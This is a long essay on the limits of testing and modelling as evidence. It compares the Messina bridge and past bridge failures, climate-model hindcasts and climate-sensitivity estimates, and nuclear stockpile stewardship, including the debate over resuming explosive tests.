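*Bridge over the Strait, 361 prescriptions and 77 indications* (John, 2026) reports the transport ministry's reply to its critics. The ministry said there were 361 conditions and compared this with about 210 for railway works costing some €7 billion. The bridge and its connections would cost about €13.5 billion, so the number of conditions per billion euros is similar. But the number doesn't show how serious the conditions are, and engineers have far more experience of railways than of 3,300 m spans.

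The project's biggest delay has been legal. A government committee approved the bridge in August 2025, but Italy's Court of Auditors refused to register the decision. Prima Pagina News (2025) lists the court's objections as breaches of European directives, weaknesses in the environmental review and a missing opinion from the transport regulator. *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci a StrettoWeb* (Calabrò, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Pietro Ciucci, the head of the bridge company, expected a new committee vote by the end of that month, followed by another review by the court. In late November the mayors of Messina and Reggio Calabria were still urging that work go ahead, according to *Bridge over the Strait, the mayors of Reggio Calabria and Messina* (John, 2026).

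### Noticing a missing mechanism in time

A test can expose a mechanism that nobody has thought of, but people tend to design tests around the mechanisms they already know. Before the Passerelle Solférino opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal any weakness, but it still swayed on opening day. The dancing was a sensible test of how the bridge responds to a strong rhythm, but an ordinary crowd reduces a bridge's sideways damping without keeping to any rhythm. A test in which steadily larger crowds walked across would have been closer to how people use a footbridge.

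Measuring how quickly vibrations die away (the damping) is often more informative than checking that they are small. Aircraft engineers do this in flight, increasing the speed in steps and watching whether the damping falls. In some kinds of flutter, the damping drops suddenly and gives little warning. But the method can detect an approaching instability even when nobody knows its cause, which a safety factor or a record of trouble-free service cannot do.

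Unexplained movements in similar structures are another warning. Before Tacoma, wind had caused small undulations in the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive ones in the Thousand Islands Bridge. Engineers have to judge such signs without knowing which will matter, even if they look clear in hindsight. In the 1990s, the cables of many cable-stayed bridges vibrated unexpectedly. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, they moved from side to side by as much as four feet. Engineers found that rainwater running down the cables made the problem worse, and they added ridges and dampers. The absence of a collapse doesn't show whether the warnings were less serious than Tacoma's or the repairs prevented a disaster. A rule against building any type of bridge that had moved unexpectedly would have stopped a very successful design, at a much greater cost than investigating the movements and adding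 dampers.

It also helps to identify which quantities take a design outside experience. Tacoma had only the third-longest suspended span of its time, but its narrow, light deck should have caused concern. Its span was 72 times the width of its deck. Messina's ratio would be about 55, which is lower but still well above the George Washington Bridge's. The combination of such a long, flexible deck with heavy trains may be more unusual. A wind-tunnel test of an empty deck can't show how a moving train and a strong wind would affect the bridge together, so engineers have to model that case separately.

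## Climate: how far does past agreement support projections of a warmer world?

Bridge engineers can test a model of a doubtful design in a wind tunnel, but climate scientists can't build a second Earth and double its carbon dioxide. They have about 150 years of thermometer readings from around the world and indirect evidence of earlier climates. They use this evidence to make projections, which are predictions conditional on an assumed scenario, such as a path of future emissions.

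### Physics on a grid

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. According to Parker's *Climate Science* (2024), scientists began building these models in the 1950s with the equations of fluid motion, and later added ocean currents, clouds, evaporation from land and melting polar ice.

The conservation of energy, mass and momentum is as reliable here as it is in engineering. But a box may be 100 km wide, and most clouds are much smaller than that, so modellers need embedded models to estimate their effects. One simple formula gives the fraction $C$ of a box that clouds cover:

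$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-h}{1-h_c}}$$

Here $h$ is the average relative humidity in the box and $h_c$ is the average humidity at which clouds start to form somewhere inside it. When $h$ is 0.9, clouds cover 29% of the box if $h_c$ is 0.8 and 42% if $h_c$ is 0.7. Nobody can measure $h_c$ with an instrument, because it stands for all the variation in humidity that the grid leaves out. Modellers have to calibrate it, which climate scientists call tuning.

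Small errors in how models represent clouds matter a great deal because clouds affect how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface. Doubling carbon dioxide changes the planet's energy balance by about 3.7 watts per square metre, so a 1% error in absorbed sunlight is about two thirds as large as that change.

A change in the energy balance that comes from outside the climate system, such as this one, is called a forcing. The planet warms until it loses enough extra heat to space to balance the forcing $F$, which gives an eventual warming of

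$$\Delta T = \frac{F}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the extra heat lost for each degree of warming. If nothing but temperature changed, $\lambda$ would be about 3.2 watts per square metre, and doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow exposes darker ground. These feedbacks reduce $\lambda$. If they reduce it to 1.2, the eventual warming is 3.1 °C. This figure, the eventual warming from a doubling, is the climate sensitivity.

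Cloud changes are the most uncertain of the main feedbacks. If they lowered $\lambda$ by another 0.4, to 0.8, the sensitivity would be 4.6 °C, and if they raised $\lambda$ by 0.4, it would be 2.3 °C. So although conservation of energy guarantees that a forcing has consequences, the amount of warming depends heavily on the embedded models.

### Why tuning weakens a match

Scientists often check a climate model with a hindcast, a run over the past century whose results they compare with the temperature record. A good hindcast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can match past warming even if its climate sensitivity is wrong.

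Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 watts per square metre and the planet has warmed by 1.2 °C. Aerosols, or pollution particles, reflect sunlight and have cancelled part of that forcing, but scientists don't know exactly how much. If they cancelled 0.8 watts, each of the remaining 2.2 watts produced about 0.55 °C of warming. If they cancelled 1.5 watts, each remaining watt produced 0.8 °C. A model built on either assumption reproduces the 1.2 °C of past warming. But in a future with 5 watts from greenhouse gases and clean air, the first model predicts 2.7 °C of warming and the second 4 °C. The two groundwater models had the same problem. They fitted the water levels equally well because those levels depended only on a ratio.

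How strongly a correct warming trend supports a model depends on what the modellers tuned it to match. Many modellers tune mainly to the present climate, for example by adjusting the model's clouds until the planet absorbs about as much energy as it emits. If the model also gets the warming trend right, that is some evidence for it. The evidence is much weaker if they tuned the model to reproduce the trend, as researchers at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Meteorology did when they adjusted clouds to lower their model's climate sensitivity. Even modellers who never tune to the trend know what it is, and they may keep looking for faults until the hindcast looks right.

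### Seventeen old projections

Nobody can tune a model to temperatures that haven't happened yet, so *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the global temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. It counts a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for their difference includes zero.

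Ten of the 17 passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly, which is a mistake about people and not about the climate. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming went with each unit of forcing, and scaled it to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

$$TCR_{implied} = F_{2x}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F_{anthro}}$$

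$F_{2x}$ is the 3.7 watts from a doubling, and $\Delta F_{anthro}$ is the change in forcing from human activity. For example, if the planet warmed by 0.7 °C while the forcing rose by 1.5 watts, the result would be about 1.7 °C. This is lower than the climate sensitivity because the ocean is still warming up. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. The scenario they thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. It assumed forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, largely because the researchers expected more methane and more of the industrial gases called halocarbons. The projected warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% too high (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

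The projections were conditional from the start, and the modellers had published the forcings they assumed, so this correction isn't an excuse made after the event. Similarly, a bridge engineer whose formula is right for a given load hasn't made an error in mechanics if twice as many lorries cross as expected.

The count of 14 makes the record look a little better than it is. Three of the 17 projections came from one model, Hansen's, so the tests were not all independent. The intervals are also wide. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was a good 0.69, but the corrected score for the 2001 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could be anything from −0.13 to 0.98. A projection can easily pass with an interval that wide.

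Some early successes also involved luck. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 after the correction. Like several others of its decade, it left out the delay that the ocean causes in the air's response to a forcing, so it produced too much warming for each unit of forcing. These projections also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their total forcing somewhat low, and the two errors partly cancelled.

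Even so, anyone who defends projections by their past success most needs a record like this one, because each projection went beyond the data available when it was made. Carbon dioxide rose from about 326 parts per million in 1970 to 407 in 2017, higher than anyone had measured before. Many people in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling, so extending the recent trend would have wrongly predicted more cooling. The record is good evidence that the global average temperature will keep rising with further forcing, but weaker evidence of exactly how much, particularly at levels of warming well beyond those tested.

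### The eruption of Mount Pinatubo

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released a large amount of sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. The eruption was a natural experiment on the whole planet, with a known date and a forcing that satellites could measure.

Hansen's group forecast the cooling from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo before most of it had happened, using the same model as for the 1988 projection. From measurements presented in September 1991, they estimated that the eruption's forcing was about 1.7 times that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) predicted that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992. The group expected it to outweigh even the warming from an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical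 Pacific.

*The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, by Parker, Wilson and colleagues, reports that the world's surface was up to 0.5 °C cooler for some months in mid-1992, roughly as predicted. The model was less accurate on details. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996), by Hansen's group, reports that the predicted cooling was somewhat too large and that the model's warming of the upper atmosphere ended too soon. Changes in the winds also made the northern continents warmer in the next two winters than a model could fully reproduce.

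Soden, Wetherald and colleagues later used the eruption to test a single feedback in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002). If the air dries as it cools, the loss of water vapour weakens the greenhouse effect and causes further cooling. The researchers ran a model three times with the eruption's haze and three times without it. They then repeated all six runs with a version of the model in which changes in water vapour could not affect the heat that escapes to space.

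| | Average cooling, June 1991 to December 1995 |
|---|---|
| Satellite observations | 0.30 °C |
| Model with water-vapour feedback | 0.31 °C |
| Model without it | 0.19 °C |

The feedback increased the cooling by about 60%, and the model did not reproduce the observed cooling without it. Another process, such as a change in clouds, could in principle have amplified the cooling by the same amount. But satellites also showed that global water vapour fell by about 3% when the air cooled by about 0.5 °C, which matched the model. Soden and colleagues had therefore checked an intermediate step in the mechanism as well as its result, much as toxicologists did when they measured the DNA damage that links aflatoxin to cancer.

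The test is convincing for water vapour, but it can't establish how much carbon dioxide will warm the planet. The model had fixed clouds, so the experiment did not test the most uncertain feedback. The haze also lasted only a couple of years, too short for the deep ocean to respond. Hansen's group noted that the short-term response to an eruption depends only weakly on climate sensitivity. Newer simulations support this. In 543 runs with 16 models, the strength of a model's response to Pinatubo had no significant correlation with its sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

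### Evidence from the last ice age

Scientists can use past climates to test climate models against a larger change over a longer time. At the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the world was roughly 6 °C colder than before industrialisation. Scientists estimate this from indirect evidence such as the chemistry of fossil shells. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that the carbon dioxide concentration was about 190 parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialisation.

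Suppose the lower greenhouse gases, the bright ice sheets and the extra dust together amounted to a forcing of −8 watts per square metre. The implied climate sensitivity is then

$$3.7 \times \frac{6}{8} \approx 2.8\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

If the true cooling was 5 °C and the forcing was −9 watts per square metre, the estimated sensitivity falls to about 2.1 °C. With 7 °C and −7 watts per square metre, it is 3.7 °C. Feedbacks may also have differed in strength in a colder world, because there was more snow and ice to melt. The ice age evidence therefore makes very low and very high sensitivities hard to defend, but it doesn't determine a precise value.

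Evidence from past climates can expose a fault that modern data missed. CESM2, an American model that reproduces the present climate well, has a climate sensitivity of more than 5 °C, meaning that it eventually warms by that much if carbon dioxide doubles. When researchers ran it under ice-age conditions, it cooled by more than 11 °C, far more than the geological evidence allows. They traced the problem to how the model simulates clouds. Few modellers tune their models to the ice age, so it is a more independent test than the past century.

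### Using the seasons to predict the loss of snow

Another method is to measure a present-day variation that involves the same process as the predicted change. If models that simulate a larger present-day variation also project a larger future change, measuring the real variation may show which projections to believe. Climate scientists call such a relationship an emergent constraint, because it emerges from comparing many models.

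The standard example comes from Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*. Albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. As the land warms, snow melts, the albedo falls, and the ground absorbs more sunlight. Hall and Qu wrote the strength of this feedback as a product:

$$\left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial T_s}\right)_{SAF} = -\,I_t \times \frac{\partial \alpha_p}{\partial \alpha_s} \times \frac{\Delta \alpha_s}{\Delta T_s}$$

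$Q$ is the sunlight the planet absorbs, $T_s$ the surface air temperature and $I_t$ the incoming sunlight. The middle term converts a change in the surface's albedo $\alpha_s$ into a change in the albedo $\alpha_p$ of the planet as seen from space. This term is about one half in most models, and their values agree to within 10%. The last term, the loss of surface albedo per degree of warming, varied by a factor of three among 17 models.

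Snow also melts every spring. Hall and Qu divided each model's fall in albedo over northern land between April and May by the rise in temperature, then compared this ratio with the same ratio for the model's warming over the next two centuries. The two ratios were almost the same in every model. Differences in the seasonal ratio accounted for 92% of the variation in the long-term one ($r^2 = 0.92$), and the slope of the line relating them was nearly 1.

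Suppose satellites find that the land's albedo falls from 0.36 to 0.28 between April and May while the air warms by 8 °C. That is a loss of 0.01 per degree. The relationship then implies that each degree of future warming will also reduce the spring albedo by about 0.01. If the incoming sunlight is 360 watts per square metre, the extra absorbed sunlight per degree is

$$360 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 1.8 \text{ watts per square metre}$$

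over those regions. Nobody has to wait a century for the figure.

When Hall and Qu compared the models with real satellite data, three came very close to the observed range, eleven had a feedback that was too weak, and three had one that was somewhat too strong. They warned that the satellites measured reflection at only one wavelength, so the true uncertainty was probably larger than the statistical error. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite data overstated the spring change by a factor of two.

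The inference is persuasive mainly because snow melts for the same reason in both cases and responds within weeks. Warming in spring and warming over a century both expose ground of the same colour. The argument rests on this shared mechanism, and the correlation among models is a check on it. Thackeray and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing prior emergent constraints on surface albedo feedback in CMIP6* that the relationship also holds in a later generation of models. Oddly, the newer models disagree about the strength of the feedback as much as the older ones did, although modellers had known for years how to check it.

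### Why other constraints failed

Researchers then looked for observations that would narrow estimates of climate sensitivity itself, with much less success. Schlund and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, retested 11 published constraints on the models of CMIP6, the latest round of an international project in which modelling groups run the same experiments. Many of the relationships were much weaker than in the previous round. They also cite an earlier test of five older constraints, in which only one held up on models that its discoverers hadn't used.

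Chance explains some of these failures. A climate model produces thousands of quantities, and there are only a few dozen models. Someone who tries 1,000 irrelevant quantities should expect about 50 to pass the usual 5% test for correlation with sensitivity. The proposal to use Pinatubo as a constraint may be an example. It relied on nine models and 23 simulations, and the relationship disappeared when many more became available.

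Sensitivity also depends on several feedbacks combined. Suppose we can infer from an observation how low clouds respond to warming. If low clouds cause most of the disagreement in one generation of models, the observation will correlate with sensitivity. If modellers then change how they represent high clouds or ice, the correlation can vanish, even though the observation is still evidence about low clouds. Schlund and colleagues therefore recommend treating such constraints as evidence about the specific process they involve. This seems right, and it explains why the snow constraint lasted, since Hall and Qu used observations of snow to predict changes in snow.

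A relationship that holds in every model might still not hold in reality, because all the models could omit the same process. Only knowledge of the mechanism behind the relationship can make that unlikely.

### Combining the evidence on climate sensitivity

In 1979 a committee led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney put the climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. For four decades more powerful computers did little to narrow that range. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues narrowed it by combining evidence from studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates. They found a 66% chance that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3 and 4.7 °C. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a similar likely range, 2.5 to 4 °C.

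The method is to calculate how probable each kind of evidence would be at each possible sensitivity, then multiply those probabilities for each sensitivity. Suppose for simplicity that the sensitivity must be 1.5, 3 or 6 °C, that each is equally probable at first, and that each of the three kinds of evidence is three times as probable at 3 °C as at either of the other values. After multiplying, 3 °C is 27 times as probable as each alternative, and the probability of 6 °C falls from 33% to about 3%.

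This works only if the errors are independent. If two of the three kinds of evidence depended on the same mistaken assumption, they would count as one, and the probability of 6 °C would be about 9%. Sherwood and colleagues knew of this danger and tested how much their result changed under different assumptions. Less favourable assumptions widened the 90% range to 2.0–5.7 °C. Their approach is attractive mainly because a fault in representing clouds, an error in estimating aerosols and a misreading of fossil shells have little to do with one another.

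Meanwhile, some new models gave much higher values for climate sensitivity. Meehl, Senior and colleagues (2020), in *Context for interpreting equilibrium climate sensitivity and transient climate response*, report an equilibrium range of 1.8 to 5.6 °C for the CMIP6 models, the widest since the 1990s. They think clouds are the most likely cause of the higher values. Representing clouds in more detail had improved some models' simulations of today's weather but had apparently made their predictions of long-term warming less accurate.

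The argument that these models are too hot relied partly on recent warming. Tokarska and colleagues (2020) found that models that overestimated warming in recent decades also project more warming in the future. Giving more weight to models that matched the observed trend lowered the typical CMIP6 warming projection for 2050 by around 15%. The IPCC followed similar reasoning in 2021 when it declined to base its main temperature projections on a simple average of the models.

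Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) describe a weakness in that argument in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*. Since about 1980 the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the east. Warm water in the west heats the upper air across the tropics, which then loses more heat to space, and cool water in the east helps to maintain low clouds that reflect sunlight. Both effects slow global warming. When researchers gave models the observed pattern of sea temperatures, even very sensitive models behaved as if they had a low sensitivity. If the eastern Pacific warms later, as most models predict, part of this slowing will disappear.

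So recent warming excludes high sensitivities less firmly than Tokarska and colleagues' method implies. The evidence from the ice age against CESM2 remains strong, because it doesn't depend on the recent pattern in the Pacific. It is reasonable to give the hottest models little weight when estimating the most likely warming, but not to rule out a sensitivity of 5 °C.

### When agreement among models is evidence

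Agreement among 30 climate models is weaker evidence for a result than agreement among 30 independent models would be. Parker connects the inference from agreement to jury theorems, which show that a majority of fairly reliable jurors is more reliable than any one of them, provided that they judge independently. Climate models don't meet that condition well, because modelling groups borrow one another's code, read the same papers and use similar computers, which limit them to similar grids. In Hall and Qu's study, three laboratories each supplied two of the 17 models.

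A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each of $n$ models has a typical error $\sigma$, and the correlation between the errors of any two is $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 30 independent models and a $\sigma$ of 1 °C, the average is typically wrong by about 0.18 °C. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 0.72 °C, slightly worse than the average of two independent models. Adding another thousand models of the same kind would barely reduce this error.

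The tropical Pacific is the clearest case of misleading agreement. Most models predict that greenhouse gases should already have warmed the east more than the west, but the west has warmed more. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) compared the observed trend from 1979 to 2023 with 495 simulations. Only one simulation had a trend as strong as the average observational estimate, and only 20 reached the lowest estimate. Natural variation in the Pacific is large, but the simulations include it, so it could explain the mismatch only if it was very unusual or larger than in the models.

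Agreement is better evidence when the models differ in the respects that might have made the result wrong. Parker applies the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's account of this to temperature records. Ships and buoys have no cities around them, so the warming they record counts against the suspicion that the land has appeared to warm because cities grew around the thermometers. Another analysis of the same city thermometers would not count against it, because the growth of cities could explain that result too.

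The same test helps show when agreement among models supports a prediction. Coarse models from the 1970s and 1980s, and much more detailed ones since, all predict that the Arctic will warm faster than the world as a whole and the land faster than the sea. Observations later confirmed both predictions. Since they survived so many changes in grids and cloud formulas, they probably don't depend on the details of either. By contrast, current models may share a fault that affects the Pacific, perhaps in the ocean around Antarctica or in their average tropical temperatures. If so, their agreement about the Pacific is only weak evidence that they are right.

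Climate scientists are therefore moving away from "model democracy", in which every model is weighted equally. Parker thinks the newer weighting methods fit the view that a model should be judged by its adequacy for a purpose. A model might then be given a large weight for Arctic ice and a small one for rain in Africa. Weighting can't correct an error that all the models share.

### Good global totals and poor local patterns

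Simpson and colleagues sorted 27 observed or predicted climate trends by how well models reproduce them. They counted ten as successes and another seven as partial successes because the models got the direction right but may have got the size or the reasons wrong. In six cases the models and observations disagreed, and four were too uncertain to call. The models also failed on trends closely related to several of the large-scale successes.

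| Large-scale trend that models reproduce | Related trend that they miss |
|---|---|
| Rise in global average temperature | Faster warming of the western than the eastern tropical Pacific |
| Rise in the total water vapour in the air | Lack of any rise in humidity near the ground in dry regions |
| Warming of the Arctic | Slight cooling of the Southern Ocean since 1979 |
| More intense extreme rainfall worldwide | Changes in European rainfall linked to a stronger winter jet stream |

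Humidity is a good example, because Pinatubo had provided strong support for water-vapour feedback. The physics that limits how much vapour air can hold is the same everywhere, but over a desert the actual amount also depends on how much water the soil can supply and where the wind comes from. In dry regions, the models simulate near-surface humidity rising almost as fast as the air's capacity for vapour, while observations show no rise on average. The models' global success therefore does not show that they handle humidity correctly in the places where drought matters most.

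Summers in western and central Europe have also become hotter and drier than models typically predict. Neither learned models nor physics-based ones reproduce the recent drying of the US Southwest, according to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025). Physicists' choice of the wrong cloud formulas can't be the only cause of that failure, since some learned models don't use those formulas.

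These lists may exaggerate the failures. Simpson and colleagues point out that researchers find it easier to publish a discrepancy than a success, and that anyone who checks enough regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance. Sometimes the observations were wrong. Scientists once thought, contrary to the models, that northern cold spells were becoming more severe, but the apparent increase came from changes in which places had data. Correcting for this brought the observations and models into agreement.

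Models can also match observations for the wrong reasons. In the previous generation of models, the only simulations that lost Arctic sea ice as fast as observed were those that warmed the whole planet too much. The match to global average temperature may have a milder version of this problem. In most models the eastern Pacific warms too much, which tends to raise the global temperature, yet many still match the observed global warming. Simpson and colleagues found that, given how little the eastern Pacific had warmed, the world had warmed more than the models' relationship between eastern Pacific and global warming would imply. Something else in the models may therefore be warming too little.

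The Earth now absorbs more energy than it emits, and models also underestimate how fast satellites show this gap has grown since 2001. A comparison with 15 models, reported in Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*, confirmed that the models lack some of the processes involved. Possible causes include falling aerosol pollution, natural variation and cloud feedbacks. If clouds are responsible, future warming could exceed the central estimates.

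None of this casts doubt on the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, which follows from the energy balance and has passed many different tests. The global average is easier to predict than a region's climate because winds and currents move heat from place to place, and errors in where a model moves it largely cancel over the whole planet, but not in a single region such as Arizona. Even globally, the cancellation is imperfect. Warm water in the western Pacific affects clouds and heat loss differently from warm water in the east, so a regional error can change the global average.

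### Rainfall and smoke over the next twenty years

Many users nevertheless need local predictions soon. *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration* (Winsberg 2026, first published online in 2025) argues that research funders are demanding predictions that climate science can't supply. Winsberg had earlier defended climate models against the general argument from the fish pond. The complaint here is narrower, that scientists built the models to study global changes over many decades, and people in other fields now use them for particular places over the next 10 to 20 years.

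Rainfall is the hardest case, because modelling how extra carbon dioxide changes it locally is still an unsolved problem. It also matters for most of the uses funders have in mind, such as crops, floods and fisheries. Short periods add to the difficulty. Even for the global average, Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* treats 15 years as the shortest reasonable period for comparing trends. Natural variation is much larger in a single region, so even a perfect model might be unable to predict whether the next 12 years in one valley will be wetter or drier than the last 12.

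Winsberg adds that climate models are more precise than they are accurate. A health researcher can download a figure for each part of a country and each year. The file doesn't show which figures are reliable, and someone who needs a projection to qualify for a grant has little reason to find out.

Winsberg's criticism is strongest for detailed numbers, and climate science can still help local planners. There is good evidence that most places will have more extreme heat, and that heavy downpours will become more intense over the world as a whole. An engineer designing a drain can use the evidence on downpours to justify extra capacity without relying on one model's rainfall projection for one town. But if her choice of drain depends on whether local rain increases by 5% or 20%, current models can't settle the choice, and she would do better to compare designs under both increases.

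Local decisions can also matter more than the climate projection. In one of Winsberg's examples, funders ask health researchers to predict the harm from wildfire smoke over the next 12 to 20 years. Smoke depends on heat and rain, but also on whether foresters burn undergrowth beforehand to remove fuel. A study that assumes fires will worsen as a climate model projects may lead officials to think the smoke is unavoidable, when controlled burning could reduce it.

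## Nuclear warheads and heat shields: can simulation replace a full test?

Climate scientists can't run the decisive test because they have only one Earth. The United States could explode a nuclear warhead to see whether its warheads still work, but it stopped doing so in 1992 and has since relied on simulation and laboratory experiments. Engineers can test pieces of a spacecraft's heat shield on the ground, but they can test the whole shield at full speed only by flying it, possibly with people on board.

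### Assessing warheads without exploding them

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Its stockpile stewardship programme now uses the records of those tests along with computer simulations, inspections of stored warheads, and experiments on materials and components. Scientists also conduct subcritical experiments, which do not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction and produce no nuclear yield. They had done 34 of these by May 2024. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command separately assess the warheads and advise the president whether a nuclear test is necessary.

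Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, argues that tests alone never established that the warheads were reliable. Miller worked on warhead design in the 1970s and later directed the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He says that designers nearly always had to alter a weapon to test it, and that each test covered only one of the many conditions in which the military might use it. Scientists could infer the total energy released, but they seldom learned why the device had behaved as it did. Experts then used calculation and judgement to work out what the result implied for the warheads in storage.

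There were also too few tests to establish reliability statistically. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of a batch would fail, testers need 59 successes in a row, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. At the same confidence level, six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

The simulations have improved a great deal since the testing era, when designers often had to calibrate a program separately for different tests, even of closely related weapons. Miller reports that today's programs match the tests of broad categories of warhead at once, often without significant recalibration. These matches are better evidence than the old ones, for the same reason that a climate hindcast is more convincing if nobody tuned the model to the temperature record. Miller concedes that no single approach can yet reproduce the whole record of tests.

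The old data also exposed a fault that took decades to explain. When Livermore's physicists compared their simulations with real tests in the 1960s, the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. The physicists eventually solved the problem with new theory, better simulations and laboratory experiments. Miller counts this among the programme's main successes. The scientists looked for the cause of the discrepancy instead of only correcting for it, which is a good sign, but the details are classified, so outsiders can't judge how completely they succeeded.

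### Margin and uncertainty

Assessors compare how far a weapon is from failing with how wrong their prediction might be. The first quantity is the margin $M$ and the second the uncertainty $U$. An invented component shows how this works. Suppose it must deliver at least 100 units of some output, and the simulation predicts 130, so the margin is 30. The assessors think that their data on materials could put the prediction out by 12 units and that the simulation itself could put it out by 9. If these errors are independent,

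$$U = \sqrt{12^2 + 9^2} = 15, \qquad \frac{M}{U} = \frac{30}{15} = 2$$

If one mistaken assumption could cause both errors, it would be safer to add them. The uncertainty would then be 21 and the ratio about 1.4.

Suppose the component has aged for 30 years. Measurements on old samples indicate that its output has fallen to 122, and doubt about the ageing adds another independent uncertainty of 8 units. The margin is now 22, the total uncertainty is 17, and the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.3. The assessors could reduce $U$ by measuring the old material more precisely, or raise $M$ by refurbishing the component. An output of 140 would raise the ratio to about 2.4. Miller writes that the laboratories increase margins at every opportunity, and that the risks have been minimal in every case so far.

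This is more informative than a safety factor, because the same margin may be ample for a well-understood component and too small for a poorly understood one. But $U$ includes only the errors that somebody has thought of. If ageing also had an unrecognised effect that took away another 25 units, the output would be 97 and the component would fail, even though the assessors had calculated a ratio above 1. Similarly, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a large margin but collapsed from a kind of failure that the margin did not cover.

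### The argument for testing again

In October 2025 President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that such tests are the job of the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant tests of the missiles that carry the warheads.

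The best technical argument for explosive testing is that the warheads are aging. Peters (2026), in *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the newest American warhead is 36 years old. Technicians have replaced many parts but kept the original plutonium, which changes as it ages. Every Cold War test used a fairly new warhead, so none directly measured how a warhead with decades-old plutonium performs. Peters quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, as saying that scientists don't know how long the plutonium components will last. Hecker nevertheless warns against new American tests, because Russia and China would probably test too and learn more than the United States would.

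Miller agrees that nobody has tested the warheads in their present, aged state. He replies that scientists can measure what ageing does to the materials, run experiments on the changed materials, and put the results into simulations that they have checked against the old tests. They can measure some of the effects of age directly.

Peters and Miller both compare the warheads to old American cars. Peters imagines a 1980 Cadillac that has spent decades in a garage and says anyone would test-drive it before crossing the country. Miller says a refurbished warhead is no more "new" than a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet. But the Cadillac can still make the trip after its test drive, while a test destroys the warhead. A successful test is evidence about other warheads only if they resemble the tested one in the respects that matter. Even a full test therefore requires an induction from one object to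 others, as when chemists generalise from one sample of bismuth.

How much a test would reveal depends on the kind of fault. If age had disabled every warhead of one type, a single test would expose the fault, even if nobody had thought to look for its cause. If age had disabled only one in ten, a single test would miss the fault 90% of the time. Miller thinks a few demonstration tests would probably work and might make the designers overconfident, which he considers the laboratories' main risk. This argument won't persuade someone who doubts the ageing studies, because they don't accept that the tests would probably work.

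Peters has identified a real gap in the evidence. The studies of aged materials narrow it considerably, but they can't rule out an effect that nobody has thought to measure. Whether that possibility justifies a test also depends on what other countries would do. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a worry that Hecker shares, that other countries would follow with their own tests and catch up.

Mark Schneider, whose 2025 case for testing prompted Miller's paper, also distrusts the annual assessments. He calls them quasi-political and says the laboratories have vested interests. Miller answers that rival teams examine every assumption. In 1992 Miller told Congress that the country was not ready for tighter limits on testing, which is some evidence that he isn't simply defending the programme. But the last broad outside review was in 1999, and Miller recommends another, which would answer Schneider's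 charge better than more assurances from the laboratories.

The case for relying on simulation will weaken if new warheads depart further from tested designs. Miller accepts that the approach is valid only while changes stay well within what the old tests covered and the margins are large enough. In 1974 he joined a team whose design used new concepts before there were adequate tools for designing with them, and the design did not perform as expected. The laboratories are now starting to consider designs that differ in some details from those already tested, and Peters expects entirely new warheads in the 2030s.

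For 27 years running, the assessors had found no technical reason to test, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*. The federation wants Congress to require the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, to certify, before any test, that simulation can't answer the question the test is meant to answer.

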